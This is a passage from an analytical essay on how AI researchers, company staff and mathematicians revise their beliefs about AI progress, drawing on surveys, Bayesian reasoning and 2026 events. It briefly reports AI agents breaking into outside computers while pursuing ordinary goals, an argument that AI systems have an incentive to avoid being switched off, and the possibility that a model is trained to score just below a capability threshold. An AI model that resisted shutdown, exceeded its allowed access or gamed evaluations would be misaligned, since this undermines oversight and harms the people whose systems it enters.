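The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the last covers only adults who use AI at work. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, describes the method in more detail. The 10,980 adults came from an online panel that people join voluntarily, and the team weighted their answers to match the population. The 1,334 employees came from every department and answered an internal poll, and their answers were not weighted. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees by November, so perhaps a quarter of the staff took part.

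The public could answer "don't know", and between 12 and 21 per cent did, depending on the question. The team left those answers out. Counting them would have lowered the share who expected a Nobel-level discovery from 39 per cent to between 31 and 34 per cent. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know". When the polling company asked a new sample of adults in September, the share expecting such a discovery had risen from 39 to 44 per cent.

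None of this comes close to explaining a gap of 52 percentage points. The two groups gave similar answers about what AI could already do, so they don't seem to disagree much about the present. They also drew the same connection between AI doing more of their own work and higher unemployment. According to 박정환, the study's interpretation is that the groups differ in their experience of AI, not in their theory of the labour market. Self-selection would produce the same result, since people who expect AI to transform science have more reason to apply to Anthropic.

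Both research teams say they asked the people closest to the technology. Karanam uses almost those words for UCL's respondents, and 박정환 reports that Anthropic's team chose its own staff for the same reason. But people close to the technology know different things about it. An engineer at Anthropic knows how the newest models behave and how fast they have improved. A professor may understand equally well why the methods work, and is freer to publish a finding that embarrasses the company. A radiologist who studies how hospitals use AI may know more than either about what happens after a model goes on sale.

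Anthropic's respondents also included salespeople and lawyers. In MacKenzie's terms, they are committed to the technology without producing the knowledge behind it, so they are likely to be in the trough. A professor is likely to be there too if they have never trained a large model but are sure, from reading other people's papers, that large models can't reason. To test MacKenzie's idea properly, Anthropic would have to report its researchers' answers separately and ask how confident they were. The 91 per cent could be nearly certain, or they could think a Nobel-level discovery slightly more likely than not.

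### Interests on the other side

Anthropic's staff have a financial reason to think AI will be powerful, because the company pays them partly in shares, which are worth far more if it is. An employee who came to think AI was a normal technology would also have to conclude that her savings were in an overpriced company. Anthropic was preparing to go public when it polled its staff. Nolan reports that it was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, and later fell closer to $1 trillion.

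This interest explains a belief that AI is powerful better than a belief that it is dangerous. Warnings about extinction might impress some investors, but they also invite regulation and drive people away. The safety community is also clearly not just part of the companies' marketing. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September over safety concerns and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

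AI safety has its own funders and culture. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one community, held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A student can find the ideas, a mentor, a grant and a first job among people who share the same beliefs, and may rarely meet anyone whose job is to challenge those beliefs.

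The surveys come from these different communities, and each found roughly what its own community would have expected. Field did his study during an AI safety fellowship and concluded that experts don't know enough about AI safety. AI Impacts, which has received money from effective altruist funders, found that many researchers take extinction seriously. O'Donovan and colleagues, who received public money, work in science and technology studies, a discipline that tends to distrust technologists' predictions. They found that researchers see AI as a normal technology. All three findings could be right, since their questions differed.

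### Origins and truth

Showing where a belief came from doesn't show that it's false, and assuming that it does is called the genetic fallacy. A professor may support open weights because she needs them for her research, and open weights may still be the better policy. If she publishes her argument, other people can check it without knowing anything about her. Similarly, LeCun's formula for compounding errors is right or wrong regardless of who pays him.

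Origins matter when people take someone's word for something. What counts then is how much more likely the person would be to say it if it were true than if it were false:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(says it | true) / P(says it | false).

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. An expert who would endorse it 80 per cent of the time if it were true, and 20 per cent if it were false, raises its probability from 50 to 80 per cent. An expert with a strong interest in the claim being accepted might endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 70 per cent if it were false, so her endorsement raises the probability only to about 56 per cent. If she would endorse it whether or not it was true, the probability should stay at 50 per cent. Discovering her motive is therefore a reason for the listener to move back towards what they would have thought without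 her, but not to believe the opposite.

Agreement among experts is also weaker evidence when their views share an origin. A second expert like the first, who reached the same view independently, would raise the probability from 80 to 94 per cent. If the second had simply picked up the view from the first, it would stay at 80. The opinions of more than a thousand employees who chose the same company and hear the same internal news should therefore count as far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. The same is true of several hundred professors who trained in the same departments and read the same critics.

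By this standard, motives should count for little when academics publish an argument about how language models work, and for more when they say AGI is decades away, which is mostly a judgement. They should count for most when company staff rely on information nobody else can see. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic is progressing falls somewhere in between. METR is independent of Anthropic and saw internal data, but because of Anthropic's redactions, everyone else has to trust METR's reading of that data.

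## What evidence would change these views, and how much of it has arrived?

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that AI will soon automate most AI research. She then sees a result that is four times as likely if such automation is coming as if it isn't. Her odds become 4 to 19, or about 17 per cent. A colleague also starts at 5 per cent, but under his theory the result is equally likely either way, so he should stay at 5 per cent.

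A new benchmark record persuades some researchers and not others, partly because it is stronger evidence against some views than against others, so both groups are reasoning correctly. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2025 that their thesis allowed for rapid gains in capability, so a higher score is little evidence against it. LeCun said that language models could not reason well because of how they work, so the mathematical results of 2026 should have changed his view considerably.

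The 5 per cent is only an illustration, and many researchers would start with a higher figure. The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave "about even" odds that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct (Grace, 2022).

Three independent results of the same strength would raise the first researcher's probability from 5 to 77 per cent. But good scores by one model on three coding benchmarks are not independent, so together they count as little more than one result.

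She must also be willing to lower her estimate. Suppose the result has an 80 per cent chance of appearing if automation is coming and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. If it fails to appear, her probability should fall from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Before she looks, she has a 23 per cent chance of rising to about 17 per cent and a 77 per cent chance of falling to about 1.3 per cent, and the average, weighted by those chances, is the 5 per cent she started with. Someone who gets more worried after each success but ignores each failure will end up convinced that automation is coming whatever happens, and a sceptic who counts only the failures will end up convinced that it isn't.

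Even if the colleague's theory is compatible with both fast and slow progress, it can't make both highly probable, because the two probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. Suppose fast progress had a probability of 50 per cent under his theory and 90 per cent under its rival. Fast progress would then be 1.8 times as likely under the rival, so seeing it should raise his probability for the rival from 5 to about 9 per cent. He can justify staying at 5 only if he really did expect what happened, and the best evidence for that is a prediction he made beforehand.

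The evidence on automated AI research is mixed. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before should raise the probability that automation is coming, and the failure of two models to match a human training method in Epoch AI's experiment should lower it. If the first result is four times as likely when automation is coming as when it isn't, and the second is half as likely, a probability of 5 per cent rises to about 10. Much of the disagreement is over what those ratios should be.

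### Bengio and Hinton

The best-known changes of mind came in 2023. Hinton left Google that May to speak freely about AI's dangers. He said he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more. GPT-4 had perhaps a trillion connections, compared with about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet it seemed to know far more than any one person. He concluded that its way of learning might be better than the brain's. He also pointed out that thousands of copies of a model can each learn something different and share it by exchanging weights, which is much faster than people explaining things to one another.

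Bengio told the US Senate in July that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might arrive within a few years or a couple of decades. He later wrote about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work could be dangerous. In October both men signed a letter asking governments and companies to do more for AI safety, according to The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023).

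Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio's testimony deserves more weight than usual because they had reason to be proud of what they had built. But Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, saw the same models and did not change his mind. He already believed that a system could be fluent without understanding the world, so he saw ChatGPT's fluency as weak evidence. That two of the three prizewinners changed their minds is also poor evidence of what thousands of other researchers, whom nobody interviewed, think.

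Comparable reversals by academic machine-learning researchers in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, in either direction. LeCun has narrowed his claims about language models but kept his conclusion, and Marcus praised the Riemann proof while explaining why it fitted what he had said before. Most people who change their minds probably don't announce it, so repeated surveys are a better way to detect shifts in opinion.

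### Forecasts that moved

AI Impacts has asked researchers similar questions since 2016. The date by which they gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. Grace and colleagues report that it then fell to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for the automation of every occupation fell from 2164 to 2116 over the same year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 2023 survey also covered more conferences, but the wider coverage made no notable difference to opinion.

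Researchers changed their forecasts for particular tasks much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as writing a hit song, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 of them it moved later. Many of the tasks were already expected soon, which left less room for change. Still, researchers who move their forecast for human-level AI 13 years earlier without expecting its component tasks much sooner probably didn't hold their original forecast very firmly.

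Researchers did not become more afraid of catastrophe as they came to expect AI sooner. The median probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The share who put it at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 per cent in 2022 to 38 per cent in 2023. Support for giving safety research higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022 and stayed at about that level in 2023. So evidence that AI is coming sooner doesn't automatically make researchers think it more dangerous, though they may still want more safety research.

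The best repeated survey with more recent data polls a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records at predicting events). Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost.

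The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming this happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Headlines tend to leave out that assumption. Multiplying the 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance implied by the median date gives a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and even odds by about 2057. These estimates are rough because medians don't combine exactly.

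The panel answered one question twice, nine months apart, about AI's impact by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of the people who answered both times, about three quarters moved by a point or less, 15 per cent moved up by more than a point and 11 per cent moved down by more than a point.

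These changes are small given how quickly AI advanced over those nine months. They also brought the experts closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite comparison, electricity. The share who thought AI's impact would most likely match electricity's rose from 38 to 53 per cent. But electricity took about 40 years to transform factories, and the panel was forecasting a comparable impact from AI within 14. On average, the experts also gave a 35 per cent chance that AI's impact would be bigger than electricity's.

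The panel may still be underestimating how fast AI is progressing. It was asked to forecast METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR scored a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Experts thought it would take until 2030 to reach eight hours, although that is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos score.

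Individual forecasters have also reversed direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* charts the AGI dates published by several people who follow AI closely. Most shortened their timelines during 2023 and 2024 and lengthened them during 2025, and everyone who changed their date in the first months of 2026 moved it earlier. Such reversals are healthy in principle, because people who respond properly to evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their forecasts will move next. But when so many move together, they are probably reacting to the same few model releases and to one another.

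### One conversation

In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, about two thirds of them academics. Nearly all had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Three quarters said very general, capable AI would arrive eventually, but only about a third of these expected it within 50 years.

Gates then put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. In each case, 55 of the researchers accepted the argument at some point in the conversation. The most common objections were that engineers would solve these problems during normal development, that people would test and supervise the systems, and that nobody would give a system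 such badly chosen goals.

Five or six months later, 51 per cent of follow-up participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. These are large effects for one conversation, whereas Field found no clear change in his respondents after they read a short warning. A long exchange in which someone answers your objections may work better than an extract. But Gates had no comparison group, people may exaggerate an effect when the interviewer asks about it, and a lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean greater worry.

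The objections are more useful than the percentages because some of them can be checked. Researchers who thought AGI would never come mostly said they couldn't see it developing from the progress at the time. Some who didn't want to work on the problem said they would need to see examples of it in current systems. Progress has since been much faster, and OpenAI's agents have broken into outside computers while pursuing ordinary goals. Interviewing the same people again would be an unusually good test of whether researchers change their minds when the evidence they asked for arrives.

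### Mathematicians

Academic mathematicians met very strong AI before most other scholars did, and few people had predicted this. In 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top journal, and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a $1 million reward each. AI solved one of those problems within three years. Respondents most often named a job in computing or mathematics when asked which occupation would be among the last that machines could take over.

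If the chance of solving a Millennium-type problem had been the same every year, a 50 per cent chance within 27 years would have meant only about a 7 per cent chance within three. The result was almost seven times likelier under a rival theory that put the three-year chance at 50 per cent. Terence Tao of UCLA, perhaps the world's best-known mathematician, was surprised too. The Riemann hypothesis was proved in November. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report, says he had estimated in October that people and AI would prove it together in about 2050.

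The first organised response was sceptical. On 2 June 2026 a group of mathematicians issued the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. It warned that AI companies have a strong commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do (The Star, *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*, 2026). Jim Portegies, who guided the drafting, told the Dutch university magazine Cursor that AI could not yet develop new theories, and he thought it an exaggeration to infer from success in mathematics that AGI was near (*Mathematicians warn about the dangers of AI in a declaration*).

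By September hardly anyone prominent was disputing AI's capabilities. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by himself and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It stated that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, notes that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest such problems.

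The medallists objected to the effect on mathematics. They argued that solving a problem is only a means to understanding, and that companies rush to announce solutions without explaining the new ideas or citing the people whose work they used. They also feared for students, who learn by struggling with problems that a machine can now solve for them. They thought other professions and the rest of society would face similar difficulties, but they did not mention extinction or ask for a pause. The harms they described are near-term, so a mathematician could be astonished by AI's progress and still put such harms first.

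Some mathematicians disagreed with the medallists about the purpose of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted that the medallists' objections would "not age well", because ideas of what counts as a proof, or as understanding one, have changed before. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agreed that there was a crisis but thought solving problems was a perfectly good aim in itself for many mathematicians, including him.

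Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, has also described evidence that went against his own research. His group in Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove theorems by working out how people do it. Language models now prove interesting theorems without that understanding, which has removed one of the group's main motives. Gowers had always known this might happen, but he writes that the speed "has taken us by surprise". Like LeCun, he had backed an alternative to scaling up language models, but he conceded that language models had done better on this task. He still thinks that understanding how people find proofs is worthwhile.

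Five days after the medallists' declaration, 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society sent the society's president a letter about a much broader concern. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* expressed "extreme concern" about the pace of AI development and what it meant "for humanity and civilisation". The signatories said that none of them had significant involvement with AI companies. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI ‘emergency’* (2026) reported that almost 200 researchers had signed within a day or so.

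Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, explained that mathematicians could add to warnings about AI, which people often dismiss as company hype, because they could see independently how fast it was improving. According to the letter, as quoted in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?* (Luckhurst, 2026), the leading models had gone in three months from "around the level of a strong student" to solving several open questions at the forefront of research. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with AI companies.

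The signatories argued that if AI could improve so quickly in mathematics, people should take seriously the risk that it would do the same in hacking, autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. Portegies had called this inference exaggerated, at least as an argument for AGI. It is strongest for hacking, where an attempt clearly succeeds or fails, much like a proof run through a checker. It is weaker for biology, where an experiment may take weeks. The mathematicians had seen AI's progress in their own subject first-hand, but they had no more expertise on weapons than other scientists.

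*МАТЕМАТИКИ ГОВОРЯТЬ ПРО НАДЗВИЧАЙНУ ЗАГРОЗУ ВІД ШІ* (Коваленко, 2026), a Ukrainian summary, points out that the mathematicians did not propose a moratorium or any particular regulation. They asked the Royal Society to declare the situation an emergency and tell the government and the media so. A conference on mathematics followed, with about 300 people in the room and another 700 online. The society's summary, quoted in Number 10's blog post *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), mainly concerned how mathematicians do, understand and share research. The warning had been about civilisation, but the discussion returned to mathematics as a discipline, perhaps because a learned society knows how to hold that discussion.

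Younger mathematicians had more immediate worries. In October, three MIT researchers, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76 per cent expected more difficulty getting an academic job. The survey began as a questionnaire for one department and spread from there, so people who were upset about AI may have been more likely to respond.

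The respondents' spending is better evidence of what they think AI can do. DeepTech reports that among those who used AI in their research, more than half disliked using it, but over 60 per cent paid for it themselves. About 17 per cent of all respondents spent $200 a month from modest stipends on the most expensive version of ChatGPT. People rarely pay that much for a tool they dislike unless they believe it works, or at least believe their competitors think it does.

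Some professors are now discussing how their profession should adapt. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, write that language models can produce a decent result within an hour, and sometimes an excellent one. They want universities to base hiring less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. If departments make such changes within a year or two, that will be some evidence against Narayanan's view that institutions take decades to adapt. If departments are still counting papers in 2035, his view will have been right for at least this profession.

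In three months, the most prominent statements by mathematicians went from warning against hype to treating AI's abilities as a fact. The signatories were not all the same people, so we can't tell how many individuals changed their minds. But the shift suggests that academics accept evidence of capability quickly when it concerns problems they have worked on themselves, and that they can accept it while still disagreeing about other questions.

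### Tests for the four beliefs

The table lists observations that would count for or against each belief. A name in brackets shows who proposed the test or whose argument implies it. A dagger marks a test that does not come from anyone who holds the belief.

| Belief | Would count against it | Would support it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will not transform the world soon | AI achieves recursive self-improvement (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Work changes slowly even as models improve fast (Narayanan and Kapoor) | AI speeds up AI research but is poor at inventing methods. Coding has sped up far more than software releases. |
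| Developers should release models openly | Attackers do much more harm with open models than without them, despite new defences (Kapoor and colleagues) | Very capable open models circulate for years without much extra harm † | Open models solve most tasks in one hacking test. Nobody has a good measure of the extra harm. |
| Present harms come first | Current systems show the failures that people fear from advanced AI (some of Gates's interviewees) | Such failures stay rare and easy to correct, while ordinary harms grow † | Agents have broken into outside systems, with little damage so far. Eight states are suing OpenAI, mainly over harm to users. |
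| Governments should not pause AI | Developers conclude that nobody can build AI safely (Amodei); rivals agree on inspections that work in a trial † | Trial slowdowns gain little time or help a more reckless developer † | No international agreement. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and outside evaluators. |

The first test is hard to apply, because recursive self-improvement comes in degrees and Narayanan and Kapoor have not said how much of it would refute their view. Repeating Epoch AI's experiment would give a clearer answer. If a model several times invented a training method as good as a recent human one it had never seen, it would be hard to argue that AI still couldn't do the creative part of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully beat trained people at forecasting elections is also a good test, since anyone can compare the forecasts with the results.

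People may disagree about what even a clear result implies. The Forecasting Research Institute and METR (2025) therefore ran a small pilot in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters predicted how AI and society would change given various hypothetical research results. Predicting in advance stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected the outcome. The participants still disagreed considerably about what such results would mean.

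Evidence on whether an open release is harmful may come too late to act on, because nobody can recall published weights. Experience with less capable models helps, but only if the next model isn't very different from them.

Some interviewees said in 2022 that present harms of a certain kind and scale would change their views. Harms of that kind have now occurred, but hardly on that scale. The Medicare breach could support the theory they doubted, or it could just reflect careless supervision. Telling these explanations apart would require seeing whether the break-ins stop once companies restrict and monitor their agents properly. If they continue, carelessness will look like a much weaker explanation.

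Opposition to a pause is the least testable of the four views. Nobody can find out whether inspections work without trying them, and people who expect them to fail have little reason to try. One way round this is to agree on the response before anyone knows how fast AI will advance. In the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks say leading experts*, a group of researchers proposes rules that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, and relax if progress slows.

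A sceptic should have little objection to such a rule. If she thinks a milestone has a 5 per cent chance of being reached in the next five years, she also thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the strict requirements won't apply in that time. Someone who thinks the milestone will probably be reached gets the protection they want. The two can support the same law without agreeing on a forecast, provided they can agree on a milestone and on who measures it. That is difficult too, because a company could train its models to score just below the line, and a model might become dangerous in a way the test doesn't cover.
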